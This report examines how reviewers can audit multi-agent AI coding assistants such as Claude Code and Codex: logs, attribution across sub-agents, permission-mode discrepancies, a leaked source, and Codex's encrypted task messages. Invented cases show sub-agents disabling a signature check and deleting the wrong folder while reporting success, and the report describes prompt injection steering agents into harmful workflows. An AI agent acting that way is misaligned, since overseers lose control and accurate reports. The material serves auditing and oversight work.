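A logging hook can fail without anyone noticing. If the script crashes or times out, Claude Code normally lets the tool call go ahead, so the action takes place with no log entry. The `onFailure: "block"` setting, available since version 2.1.295, stops the action instead. This makes the log more complete, but a broken logging server would also stop the developer's work.

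### Codex's threads and logs

Codex stores the tree more directly than Claude Code, where a reviewer without traces has to work out the links between parent and child by searching for IDs. *Codex Source Dive (III)*, an analysis of the product's source code, explains that each sub-agent is a persistent thread whose path begins at `/root`. If the invented case had run in Codex, config-editor's path would have been `/root/upgrade_lead/test_fixer/config_editor`, which names every parent in order. Codex also saves each link between parent and child so it can rebuild the tree after a restart.

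For each sub-agent, Codex's registry holds an ID, the path, a nickname, a role and the last task message. If a sub-agent received a follow-up task, the registry may hold only the later message, and a reviewer would have to look for the first one in the thread's history. Some of these messages may also be unreadable because Codex encrypts them. During a run, a user can switch between threads and read them with the `/agent` command.

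OpenAI describes batch jobs that start one sub-agent per spreadsheet row and export a file with each row's status, last error and result. The file shows which sub-agents failed.

Codex's telemetry has similar defaults to Claude Code's. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* says that the export is off by default and, once enabled, omits the text of user prompts unless a second setting includes it. *Codex CLI Observability* (2026) lists the events, including one at the start of each conversation that records the approval policy, the sandbox settings and the connected MCP servers. A reviewer can use that event to establish what an agent could do at the time. Every event has a conversation ID, but the listed common fields don't include a parent, so a reviewer would probably have to combine the events with the saved thread tree.

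In May 2026, OpenAI described how it uses these logs on its own staff's machines. It wrote that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and defenders have to work out why. When a security tool on a laptop raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs for the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approvals, and any network blocks. It then passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the behavior was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI's sample configuration for this turns on logging of user prompts. The company gives no figures for the triage agent's accuracy and doesn't discuss how to distinguish between sub-agents in the logs.

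### One name for every agent outside the tool

Records outside the coding tool rarely distinguish agents. Git attributes a commit to the person named in the developer's git settings, the operating system lists the developer's account as the owner of every process, and a cloud provider logs the owner of the credentials. In the invented case, the developer and all four agents would appear as one person in all three logs. Anthropic confirms that Claude Code has no service account, so its telemetry also records the developer's identity on each event. If the developer signs in with an API key, the events have only an installation ID and a session ID unless an administrator adds a name. Giving each agent its own identity would let these records distinguish them, but that requires a different authorization design.

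Until then, a reviewer has to connect the outside record to the tool's record through something they share. For commits, this can be the commit's identifier, which Claude Code has included in the event for a successful `git commit` since version 2.1.269, when the logging of tool details is on. The reviewer can search for the identifier to find the session, the tool call, and then the agent that committed the change. In the invented case, a different agent had made the change.

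Timestamps are often the only link between a sub-agent's actions and the logs of other systems. If two sub-agents both ran cloud commands at 14:05, the cloud log may not show which one deleted a server. When tracing is on, Claude Code passes each shell command an identifier for the current span in the environment variable `TRACEPARENT`. A deployment script could write this value to its own log, and a reviewer could then match the log entry to the exact span. Someone would first have to change the script to record the value.

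### An activity record doesn't prove a motive

The records in the invented case show that test-fixer told config-editor to turn off the signature check, but not why. Suppose test-fixer's transcript shows that it read the library's migration guide four minutes earlier, and that the guide recommends disabling signature checks during testing. The guide is then a likely source of the idea, but an error message could also have prompted it.

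The case that the guide led test-fixer to disable the check would be stronger if the task message repeated an unusual phrase from the guide, or if test-fixer tried other fixes until it read the guide and then immediately changed its approach. The reviewer could also rerun that step several times in a disposable environment, with and without the guide. If test-fixer disables the check in nine out of ten runs with the guide and in none without it, the guide very probably caused the behavior, though a rerun never reproduces the original run exactly.

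The model's own account is weaker evidence. A transcript can include reasoning the model wrote before it acted, but this is also generated text and may omit what actually influenced the model. Resuming test-fixer and asking for an explanation is less reliable still, because the model writes the answer after the event and it may be plausible but wrong. Resuming test-fixer also starts a new run under the same ID, so the reviewer should copy the transcript first.

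Attributing failures automatically is harder still. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure, using logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems and checking the answers against human labels. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The failures were ordinary wrong answers, with no attacker trying to hide the cause.

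These figures apply to judging which agent's mistake mattered. They don't apply to finding which agent made a tool call, because that agent can be identified from a matching ID without a model. In the invented case, a model might assign fault to config-editor for the edit, to test-fixer for the instruction, or to upgrade-lead for committing without looking, and a team would want a person to make that judgment.

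### Logs that an agent or user can edit

A transcript is good evidence of an accident, because nobody had a reason to change it, but it is weaker evidence if someone might have had a reason. Only ordinary file permissions protect it, so the developer can edit or delete it, and any agent that runs commands under the developer's account without a sandbox may be able to as well.

Events that have reached a central server are much safer because nobody can change them from the laptop. Administrators can set the destination in managed settings, which override the developer's own, but the developer can still turn the export off unless the managed settings also specify the exporter. Managed hooks are similarly protected because the developer's own settings can't disable them.

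Central events can also help check a local transcript. When a sub-agent finishes, Claude Code exports an event with the number of tool calls the sub-agent made. If that event shows 31 calls and the transcript contains 28, some entries may be missing. Events also have a counter that goes up by one within each Claude Code process, so a gap in the numbers suggests lost events. The counter restarts when the user resumes a session in a new process, so a reviewer should sort the events by time first.

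None of this helps if someone has altered Claude Code itself or controls the whole machine, because the central server would then receive the false records too. For a serious incident, the reviewer needs at least one record made elsewhere, such as the git server's push log or the cloud provider's audit log. These logs show only the developer's name, but they can confirm that an action took place and when. The tool's own records can then help identify the agent.

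## Reviewing a closed assistant from the outside

Transcripts and logs show what a sub-agent did on the developer's machine, but whether it should have been able to do that depends on software that many vendors don't publish. Reviewers can still learn a lot about a closed product, but they first have to work out which parts they can inspect.

### Which parts a reviewer can see

The table divides a commercial assistant into six layers. "Published" means the vendor releases the material, and "observable" means a reviewer can see it on their own machine.

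| Layer | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local configuration and actions | observable | observable | observable | observable |
| Client code (the program on the developer's machine) | hidden, but an early 2026 copy leaked | published | hidden | hidden |
| Built-in prompts | observable in logged requests | published with the client | hidden | hidden |
| Model routing (which model answers a request) | partly observable | partly published | hidden | hidden |
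| Approval classifier | documented, but the model is hidden | client side published, model hidden | not established | not established |
| Orchestration on the vendor's servers | hidden | hidden | hidden | hidden |
| Main sources | Anthropic | Rombaut; Barbaste and colleagues | Rombaut; Barbaste and colleagues | Rombaut; Barbaste and colleagues |

The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026, and the other columns on studies from earlier in the year. For Cursor and Copilot, those studies establish only that outsiders cannot read the code of Cursor's AI backend, Cursor CLI, Copilot Workspace or Copilot CLI. The remaining "hidden" entries follow from that. Other Copilot products may be more open. A reviewer of any of these four products can still watch which files change and which processes start.

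Claude Code's source is closed, but a reviewer can still observe some of what its sub-agents do. It has an option to log whole requests to the model, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to version 2.1.111. These logs include the built-in prompts, so a reviewer can read what a sub-agent was told besides its task message. They can't include anything the server adds after the request arrives. The `/tasks` list shows which model each sub-agent runs on.

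Codex has the opposite arrangement, with an open client and a closed service. Rombaut could read the code that sends risky tool calls to a separate reviewing model, called Guardian, and see which model the code named, but the code doesn't show how that model decides. Codex also encrypts some task messages, so not every message is readable even though the client is open.

A product can also become less open. Google developed Gemini CLI in public, but Barbaste and colleagues report that its successor, Antigravity CLI, is a compiled program without published source. In April 2026, Anthropic changed its client from bundled JavaScript to a compiled program, which is harder to read, and gave no reason in the changelog.

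### What two studies found by reading source code

Rombaut began with 22 candidates and kept the 13 that were built for coding, had readable source, and weren't near-copies of one another. He analyzed each at a fixed commit with the same template and tied every claim to a file and line number. He used AI coding assistants to navigate the code and checked their observations against the source.

Five of the 13 can start sub-agents, each by a different mechanism:

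| Tool | How it delegates | Detail that matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model has tools to start, message, resume, wait for and close sub-agents | The software disables these tools at the depth limit |
| OpenCode | The model picks a specialist whose permissions the software sets | The search specialist normally has no writing tools, but it keeps the shell |
| OpenHands | The parent's controller creates a child controller | The delegation enters the same event history as other actions |
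| Gemini CLI | A sub-agent runs its own loop with a turn limit and a deadline | After the deadline, it gets one last turn to produce output |
| Cline | The model calls one of two delegation tools | None reported |

A reviewer without the source might take a long time to discover some of these details. OpenCode's search specialist can write files through its shell, the same weakness the auditor sub-agent had in the earlier worked example. In Gemini CLI, a report that reads like a finished answer may have been written after time ran out.

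Barbaste and colleagues chose eleven systems that varied in design, maturity and market position. They included one from each of four large model providers and used July 2026 releases for most of them. Eight of the eleven support several agents natively, Pi does so through extensions, and Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent don't. Six systems appear in both studies, which agree that Codex, OpenCode, OpenHands and Gemini CLI delegate and that Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent do not. The results don't show that delegation became more common between the two studies, because the samples differ.

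The July study also compared eight systems with their April copies. Over those three months, rules about how agents should behave moved from prompts into configuration. This should help reviewers, who can compare two configuration files far more reliably than they can predict how a model will respond to a reworded prompt.

Rombaut left out closed products, which keeps every claim checkable but excludes some of the most widely used assistants. Barbaste and colleagues listed Copilot CLI and Cursor CLI only in a survey of the market, but they included Claude Code by reading a leaked copy of its source from March 2026. They warn that the copy may differ from 2.1.206, the current release in July. Neither study tested security. Reading source code can show which limits the software enforces, but not how often a model will try something those limits allow.

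### What the Claude Code leak revealed

The leaked files contained Claude Code's internal prompts and its logic for permissions, prompt injection and orchestration, but no model weights, training data or customer data. Salmon (2026), in *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows*, reports that researchers who read the code found a fault in the deny rules. In some complex workloads, Claude Code asked the user to approve a forbidden action instead of blocking it. A developer at the keyboard could still refuse, but in an automated run with approvals granted in advance, there might be nobody to do so.

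Salmon mentions no attack that used the fault. The head of one security company said that Anthropic had a fix internally but had not shipped it. Anthropic's changelog for 17 April lists a fix to how deny rules match shell commands, though the entry doesn't mention this fault. The documentation alone would not have revealed the problem, because it described deny rules as firm.

The leak also showed how much of the defense depends on the model. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium found real technical controls, such as sandbox isolation, alongside many instructions that tell the model to be careful or to use its judgment. This matches Anthropic's own distinction: Claude Code enforces permission rules, while instructions only influence what the model tries to do. For a reviewer, an instruction to watch for prompt injection is therefore a reason to measure how often the model obeys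 it, not a control to rely on. (Most of the people Salmon quotes work for companies that sell security products.)

*Security & Permissions*, a set of unofficial notes on the code, lists an internal permission mode for sub-agents called "bubble", which is not among the six modes Anthropic documents. The name suggests that a sub-agent's permission requests pass up to the session above it, which would fit the documented behavior of showing them in the main session. The notes are a weak source, but they suggest that the documented list of modes may be incomplete.

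More reassuringly, Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code treats every tool as unsafe to run in parallel unless the tool's code marks it as safe, so an agent can read several files at once but makes its edits one at a time. This only orders the calls within one agent's loop, so it probably would not have saved the 25 drafts in the rulestack incident, where two agents were working in the same folder.

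### The workflow sub-agents that ignored their documented mode

Anthropic released dynamic workflows in May 2026, after the leaked copy was made, so the copy could not show how the workflows' sub-agents behaved. Reviewers had to rely on the documentation and tests.

A copy of Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* saved in June stated that a workflow's sub-agents "always run in acceptEdits mode", whatever the session's mode. By that account, they could edit project files without asking, but most shell commands, web requests and MCP calls needed an allow rule or the user's approval. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* reported that in version 2.1.168 the sub-agents instead inherited the session's mode. In a bypassPermissions session they also ran in bypassPermissions, and in auto mode the classifier decided in place of the user.

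PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, and its post ends by offering a demonstration of the service, so it profits from such findings. The post doesn't explain how the company ran its test, but the claim is specific enough for anyone with that version to check. *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026) dates the release to 6 June and, citing the official changelog, describes it only as bug fixes and reliability improvements, without mentioning the sub-agents' mode.

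PromptArmor's longer post, *What is the risk of Claude Dynamic Workflows?*, explains who was exposed. An organization might have approved workflows because it believed the sub-agents had limited access. A single run can start up to 1,000 sub-agents. PromptArmor says Anthropic turned the feature on for all users on 8 June, although Anthropic's documentation said Pro subscribers had to enable it themselves.

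The discrepancy was less serious for a developer who had already chosen bypassPermissions, since the main agent could act without prompts anyway. It could even have made default-mode sessions safer. If sub-agents inherited that mode too, they would have asked before editing files, although the documentation said they wouldn't. The discrepancy mainly harmed people who treated acceptEdits as an upper limit.

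Anthropic does not appear to have replied to PromptArmor in public, but the documentation has changed:

| Subject | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission mode of a workflow's sub-agents | always acceptEdits | chosen by the rules for all sub-agents |
| Starting a workflow in an unattended run | starts immediately | no launch prompt, but deny rules, ask rules and dontAsk mode apply |
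| Task messages written by a workflow script, in auto mode | no statement | do not count as the user's request |

Under the rules for all sub-agents, a session in acceptEdits, auto or bypassPermissions mode passes that mode to its sub-agents. Anthropic's current wording therefore agrees with what PromptArmor observed, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the behavior or the documentation was wrong in June. Anthropic may have intended acceptEdits as a limit and later given it up, which would be a weakened control. Or it may have always intended sub-agents to take the session's mode and described this incorrectly, which would be a documentation error.

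The change in the last row partly addresses another of PromptArmor's concerns. The company argued that an injected instruction could lead Claude to write a harmful workflow, and that the classifier reviewing the sub-agents would probably have no information about where the idea came from. The classifier's input now indicates that the task message is not the user's own request, but not what prompted it. Anthropic also reports fixing a related fault. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword that requests a workflow also worked in outside text, such as a relayed comment on a proposed code change. It now works only in a prompt the user types.

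Repeating PromptArmor's test takes care, because many tests would give the same result under either description. In an acceptEdits session, both descriptions predict the same behavior. In a bypassPermissions session, creating a file inside the project doesn't distinguish them, since both modes allow it. Creating an empty file outside the project, in a disposable container, does distinguish them, because acceptEdits would prompt and bypassPermissions wouldn't. In a default session, creating a file inside the project works, because acceptEdits would allow it without prompting and default would prompt.

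### Reasons for secrecy and replies to them

Competition is one reason to keep an assistant's code private, and rivals do copy. Codex adopted the names of Claude Code's hooks word for word, and a community project called Claw Code reimplemented Claude Code's design after the leak and gained about 100,000 GitHub stars within days. But hiding the source doesn't protect hook names, because they have to be public for anyone to use them. OpenAI also publishes the client of a directly competing product, which suggests that a vendor can stay competitive without keeping this layer secret.

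The risk of abuse is a better reason to keep the code secret. Analysts told Salmon that the leak gave attackers a reference for refining their techniques and might help criminals build convincing copies that steal credentials. But the code had already spread through more than 1,900 forks. Secrecy now mostly affects people who won't use leaked material, probably including many of the companies that want to review the product.

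Secrecy protects some controls more than others. An attacker who knows a model-based classifier's exact prompt could find it easier to mislead, but a sandbox that blocks writes outside a folder still blocks them after the attacker has read its code. Vendors therefore have a fair case for keeping some detection prompts private, but a much weaker case for hiding which permission mode a sub-agent gets.

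Designs also change quickly, and a vendor may not want to document an experiment that could be gone in a week. Tech Dev Notes, an unofficial site, found switches in one Claude Code release with names such as `AMBER_ASTROLABE` and `BISON_CAIRN`, but outsiders can't tell from the names what they do. But in the workflow case, the published documentation was wrong, and customers could have relied on it. Vendors could avoid this without describing every experiment if they announced each change to a permission rule with the version it applies to, as Anthropic already does for many settings.

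### What tests, contracts and audits can establish

A black-box test gives the product an input and observes what it does, without access to its code. One confirmed failure is enough to show that a claimed limit doesn't always hold. Success is harder to establish, especially when a model makes the decision. If a classifier blocks a harmful action in all 60 of 60 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 5%, since a system with that rate would pass all 60 about one time in 20:

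0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A few trials per setting are usually enough to test a fixed rule in the client, because the same input should give the same result each time. The model can still refuse to attempt the action, so the reviewer needs the transcript to check whether the model tried it.

A contract can require the vendor to announce changes to permissions, report incidents, keep certain records or allow an audit. It can also let the customer leave or claim damages if the vendor doesn't comply. But the contract itself provides no evidence of how the software behaves. A clause guaranteeing that workflow sub-agents run in acceptEdits mode would have been little use in June to a customer who couldn't tell that the sub-agents were running in another mode.

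In an audit under confidentiality, the vendor shows its private code and records to an auditor, who publishes only the conclusions. Of these methods, only this one allows direct examination of server-side orchestration. For example, an auditor could check whether the classifier receives a sub-agent's task message and whether staff can change the classifier's rules without a second person's approval. Readers have to trust the auditor, and they need to know which version, systems and dates the audit covered, because a conclusion that "the approval system was reviewed" means little if the auditor saw only the client.

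Apollo Research, an outside organization, supplied synthetic attacks for testing auto mode, but Anthropic published the results, after fixing some of the problems the attacks revealed. This is more informative than a test designed entirely by the vendor, but less independent than an audit report the vendor can't edit.

### How a server-side change makes a test result stale

Version pinning means staying on a tested client version. Since June 2026, organizations have been able to require an approved range of Claude Code versions, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). Pinning version 2.1.168 would have kept its client code constant while a reviewer investigated its sub-agents.

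Pinning also keeps old faults. A team that stayed on 2.1.168 would not have the later rule that stops an agent file from giving a sub-agent bypassPermissions on its own. Versions before 2.1.113 could also produce misleading transcripts. A message the user typed while viewing a running sub-agent could be missing from the sub-agent's transcript and attributed to the parent, so a reviewer might blame the parent for the user's instruction.

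More importantly, pinning the client doesn't fix what happens on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's documentation describes several changes that can take effect without a new client version:

| Change | Earlier result that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic temporarily turns off auto mode | which mode a session starts in |
| Anthropic changes a feature flag, a switch that the client downloads | which features and defaults are active |
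| An organization changes its server-managed settings | which permission rules apply |
| A model name such as `opus` comes to mean a newer version | whether a sub-agent attempts an action |
| Anthropic updates the check behind auto mode | which actions the classifier blocks |

The first row can change the result of a permission test even when every file on the machine is the same. In an auto session, the auditor sub-agent can probably create a harmless file despite its plan setting. If Anthropic has turned auto mode off, the next session starts in default mode, where the plan setting applies and the same request should fail or prompt. A reviewer who recorded only the client version couldn't explain why the two results differ.

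The classifier is even harder to keep constant. Recent versions of Claude Code can send auto mode's check to Anthropic's servers or use a built-in classifier. Since 6 November, if telemetry or feature flags are off and the server can't check a call, Claude Code has asked the user or denied the call instead of falling back on the built-in classifier. Setting the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0` keeps the built-in classifier in use. Anyone who publishes a block rate for auto mode should therefore say which classifier produced it.

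Reviewers can remove some of this variation. On 6 November Anthropic added `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, which stops the client from downloading flags and leaves each at its built-in default. Using a full model ID instead of a short name keeps a sub-agent from moving to a newer model when the short name is reassigned, and a separate setting can force every ordinary sub-agent onto one model. Sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans normally start in auto mode, but with flags off, sessions start in default mode unless the user configures another. A more repeatable test may therefore be less representative of the product most subscribers use.

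A sensible compromise is to run the same test twice, once with flags off and once with the organization's normal settings. If only the second result changes while the client version stays the same, the cause is probably in the flags or on the server. Each result should be recorded with the client version, session mode, date, model and number of trials. Because the server may change without notice, the most important tests should also run on a schedule, not only after upgrades. A weekly test could leave a change unnoticed for up to seven days, which may be acceptable for a sub-agent that searches documentation but probably isn't for one that can deploy to production.

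## Encrypted task messages in OpenAI's Codex

In June 2026, OpenAI changed Codex so that some task messages from a parent agent to its sub-agents reach the developer's machine encrypted, and only OpenAI can decrypt them. For the affected models, the local history no longer shows what the parent told the sub-agent to do. A reviewer can still read which commands the sub-agent ran and which files it changed, and the client is still open source.

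### When the change arrived and which models it affects

The encryption is part of MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two systems for running sub-agents. In the bug report *Regression* (issue 28058 in Codex's GitHub repository), ignatremizov traces it to pull request 26210, which OpenAI merged on 5 June, and lists versions after 0.137.0 as affected. In *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, Vaughan (2026) accordingly names 0.138.0, released on 8 June, as the first version with encryption.

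At first, only people who used MultiAgentV2 would have noticed the change, because the pull request didn't affect the older system. *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that version 0.144.4, released on 14 July, included a model catalogue that made MultiAgentV2 mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. According to a vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026), Sol's metadata selects MultiAgentV2 regardless of the feature switch in the user's settings.

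Sources disagree on whether GPT-5.5's task messages are encrypted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported in mid-July that OpenAI had apparently switched the model back to readable messages. Two days later, Vaughan still listed it as encrypted, citing only issue 31097, in which a user complained that GPT-5.5 used MultiAgentV2 even with the feature turned off. That issue may describe the situation before the switch, so The Decoder's account is probably more current.

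| Model | Task messages in Codex, July 2026 | Messages between agents in OpenAI's API, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | encrypted, then apparently readable again | model not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | readable | encrypted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | encrypted | encrypted |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | released later | encrypted |

The last column comes from OpenAI's guide to the multi-agent mode of its Responses API, the service through which programs call its models. In that mode, OpenAI's servers start the sub-agents and pass messages between them. The guide shows that OpenAI still uses encrypted messages and has extended them to the GPT-6 family, but it doesn't cover the Codex client. Codex probably treats the GPT-6 models the same way, though there appears to be no public confirmation. A reviewer can check an installed version by delegating a harmless task and seeing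 whether the stored message is readable.

### The path of a task message

Before the change, the parent's model wrote the task message on OpenAI's servers, and the API returned it as ordinary text inside a tool call. Codex saved that text in the local history and sent it back to the API as the sub-agent's input. With MultiAgentV2, the path is:

1. The parent's model writes the task message on OpenAI's servers, as before.
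2. The Responses API encrypts the message and sends the tool call to the developer's machine.
3. Codex stores the ciphertext in a field called `encrypted_content`. The `content` field, which used to hold the readable text, stays empty.
4. To start the sub-agent, Codex sends the same ciphertext back to the API.
5. The API decrypts it, and the sub-agent's model reads the plain text.

The readable text therefore never exists on the developer's machine, and Codex has no key to recover it. *The Encrypted Delegation Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) points out that this is not end-to-end encryption, because OpenAI can read every message. The encryption hides the text from the user and anyone else who can read the user's disk.

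Messages and follow-up tasks that a parent sends to a running sub-agent take the same path, so later corrections are hidden too. In July, OpenAI's pull request 33030 also removed the task text from the list of agents that Codex can display.

AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends encrypting messages between agents and signing them so that the receiving agent can verify who sent an instruction and that nobody altered it. It also recommends separate keys for each trust zone (a group of systems that trust one another). An organization that builds its own agents would normally control those keys, but in Codex, the organization that has to investigate an incident holds no key.

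Encryption has also made delegation less reliable. According to The Decoder, several developers reported that sub-agents could not start work because decryption failed, sometimes even when the parent and sub-agent used the same model.

### What stays readable

*Codex Is Still Open Source* makes clear that the change affects the messages and not the sub-agent's whole run. Combined with the other accounts, it gives this picture of the local records:

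| Record | In Codex with MultiAgentV2 |
|---|---|
| The call that started the sub-agent, and its time | readable |
| Task message and later messages from the parent | ciphertext |
| Commands and other tool calls, with their output | readable |
| Changes to files | readable |
| The sub-agent's report | readable |
| The model's full reasoning | ciphertext, as before the change |
| Summary of older conversation after compaction | ciphertext, as before the change |

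As the last two rows show, Codex already stored some text that only OpenAI's servers could read. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) distinguishes hidden reasoning, which concerns how one model reached its answer, from a task message, which sets another agent to work on the developer's files.

Programs that use the API directly may lose more, because in the sample records in OpenAI's guide, a sub-agent's message back to the main agent is also encrypted. The program still receives the text each sub-agent produces, labeled with the agent's name, so it can save that text in place of the encrypted message. The samples also show `fork_turns` in readable form. This setting determines how much of the parent's conversation the sub-agent receives. If its value is `all`, a reviewer who has the parent's conversation knows most of what the sub-agent could read, apart from the task message.

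The gap also affects approvals, because a Codex user who opens a sub-agent's thread before answering its request will see the command and the work leading up to it, but not the instruction that prompted them.

### A deleted directory with three possible explanations

Suppose a developer asks Codex to delete temporary files. The project has a folder called `cache`, which each build recreates, and another called `cached-data`, which holds measurements that nobody has committed to git. The main agent starts a sub-agent called cleaner, which deletes `cached-data` and reports that it removed the cached files.

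The local history shows when cleaner started, the command it ran, and its report. It doesn't show which of these messages cleaner received:

| Possible task message | What went wrong | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder `cached-data` | The main agent chose the wrong folder | Have the main agent verify a folder's contents before delegating its deletion |
| Delete the folder `cache` and nothing else | Cleaner misread a correct instruction | Limit cleaner's write access or change its model |
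| Delete the cached data | The message was ambiguous | Require exact paths in task messages |

Each of these could leave exactly the same readable record. A reviewer's judgment between a bad instruction (B) and a good one misread (M) should follow the evidence (E) like this:

P(B | E) / P(M | E) = [P(E | B) / P(E | M)] × [P(B) / P(M)]

If cleaner's command and report are equally likely under both explanations, the fraction in square brackets is 1, and a reviewer who started at even odds is still at even odds after reading the whole local history. A readable task message would usually show which explanation is correct, because it contains the instruction itself.

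Other records can provide weak evidence of the cause. A misreading is more likely if cleaner listed the contents of `cache` before deleting `cached-data`, and a bad instruction is more likely if it went straight to `cached-data`. Neither pattern is conclusive, since an agent with a correct instruction can also go straight to the wrong folder.

Summaries of the main agent's reasoning might have helped, but some of those have been missing too. Hyrax reports that one contributor checked 3,467 saved sessions in July and found empty placeholders instead of reasoning summaries in 194 of them, about 6%. OpenAI doesn't support these summaries in the API's multi-agent mode. The reviewer could also resume cleaner and ask it to repeat its instruction, but couldn't check the answer against the ciphertext.

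The missing message matters most to a security review when someone may have planted the instruction. Suppose both agents had read a web page that recommended deleting `cached-data`. If the main agent copied the recommendation into the task message, it may have sent the injection to other sub-agents too. If cleaner acted on the page directly, the damage may be limited to what cleaner did. The readable records might not show which happened.

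### OpenAI has given no reason

OpenAI did not explain the encryption in the pull request, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no public explanation elsewhere. The November guide describes the encrypted messages without giving one. Outsiders have made several guesses:

- OpenAI wants to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on a stronger model's output. Many developers suspect this, and The Decoder considers it plausible because good task messages are useful training data.
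- The encryption protects privacy. The API already encrypts intermediate results so that a client can send them back later without OpenAI having to store them in plain text.
- It protects against prompt extraction, in which hostile text tricks a sub-agent into revealing its instructions.
- It keeps messages from being altered on the way, or fits Codex to a service that OpenAI runs on its servers.

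OpenAI has not confirmed any of these theories. Vaughan favored distillation on 17 July and prompt extraction ten days later, which shows how little evidence outsiders have. Prompt extraction seems the weakest of the four, because the sub-agent's model receives its instructions in plain text and could still repeat them in its report. The distillation theory better explains why OpenAI would hide the text from its paying users, but the privacy theory fits an existing practice and doesn't require a secret motive.

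### The proposal to keep an audit copy

In issue 28058, the developer Ignat Remizov proposes that Codex store a readable copy of each task message beside the encrypted one. Remizov is chief technology officer of Zolvat, a payment service, and has built the proposal into a fork of Codex (here, a modified version of the program). A second post by Vaughan, also titled *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* and dated 27 July, describes its three modes:

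| Mode | What Codex sends to the sub-agent's model | What Codex stores locally |
|---|---|---|
| `encrypted` | ciphertext | ciphertext |
| `encrypted_with_audit` | ciphertext | ciphertext and a readable copy |
| `plaintext` | readable text | readable text |

With the middle mode, the question about cleaner would have taken seconds to answer. Codex would also show the copy in the terminal, so a user could catch a bad instruction before cleaner acted on it. The copy is limited to 8 KiB, roughly 1,300 English words, which is enough for most task messages.

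Its main weakness is that the copy might not match the message. Codex can't decrypt the ciphertext, so the readable text has to come from OpenAI's servers separately. Vaughan's diagram shows the parent's model supplying both, and the fork changes the definitions of the delegation tools, so the model presumably writes the message twice. It could then write "delete `cache`" in the copy and "delete the cached data" in the real message. A mismatch would mislead a reviewer more than a missing message, because the copy looks like proof of what was sent. Only OpenAI could avoid the problem, by making the copy on its servers from the same text it encrypts.

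Writing messages twice also uses more tokens, though not many. With 39 sub-agents and an illustrative 300 tokens per task message, the copies would add 11,700 tokens to the run. A more serious drawback is that any password or customer name in a task message would again be stored in plain text on the developer's disk. Codex already stores command output that way, so the copy would add to an existing risk.

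Whether a readable copy on the user's machine would harm OpenAI depends on why it encrypts the messages, which it has not disclosed. The copy would do no harm if OpenAI only wants to avoid storing plain text on its servers, but it would defeat an effort to stop competitors from collecting task messages for distillation, because a competitor could turn on the same setting. Vaughan's argument that an audit copy would satisfy both sides therefore holds only if distillation is not the reason.

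Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook* that OpenAI had not adopted the proposal by version 0.145.0. Vaughan's 25 July post mentions an OpenAI contributor who declined changes because the protocol was still under development. Two days later, Vaughan wrote that the issue was open without an official response. These accounts are consistent if the contributor wasn't speaking for the company. The November guide describes no setting for a readable copy.

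### Workarounds and which ones are likely to work

The readable text never leaves OpenAI's servers, so a workaround that intercepts the message on its way to the sub-agent captures only ciphertext. This applies to an AI gateway, a program between Codex and OpenAI that records their traffic, although Vaughan's *Playbook* recommends one. A hook on the delegation tools can log when and how often Codex started a sub-agent, but it also receives the message as ciphertext.

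Vaughan also suggests adding an instruction to AGENTS.md that tells the parent to write each task to a log file before delegating it. This is easy to try, but the parent may skip this step, and the log entry, like an audit copy, can differ from the real message.

Switching to Luna was a more reliable solution in July, because Luna still used the older system. A company could even use Codex's `requirements.toml` file to allow only models that used that system. But Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's API now also offers it with encrypted messages, so a team would need to check that Codex still stores Luna's task messages in readable form. The setting meant to force the older system is less reliable, because users reported in issue 31097 that GPT-5.5 and Sol override it.

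The most reliable option is to avoid Codex's built-in delegation. Instead, a script can start separate Codex sessions and give each one its task as an ordinary prompt, after saving the prompt to a file. The saved text is then exactly what the session received, whichever model runs it. However, the team has to write its own orchestration and record which session belongs to which job. This is probably worthwhile for sessions that can delete data or deploy software, but not for ones that only search code.

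OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says Enterprise and Edu customers can get Codex activity logs through the company's Compliance Platform, which may give them another way to read task messages. As of mid-July, OpenAI had not disclosed whether the logs include these messages in readable form, so a customer who depends on them should get a written answer from the company.

### Whether the encryption breaches the EU AI Act

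In a 27 July post, Vaughan calls the compliance gap "potentially disqualifying" for companies, mainly because of Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. On Vaughan's reading, a log of ciphertext that only OpenAI can decrypt doesn't meet that requirement, which would apply from 2 August 2026.

However, a coding assistant is not automatically a high-risk system. The Act's high-risk category mainly covers AI in certain regulated products and listed uses such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, which don't include general software development. If a company uses Codex to write a program that screens applicants, the program may be high-risk. Article 12 then concerns the events the program logs when it runs, and doesn't require a log of every instruction the programmers' tools exchanged while building it.

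The date is also wrong. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). It took effect on 27 July, the day Vaughan published the post.

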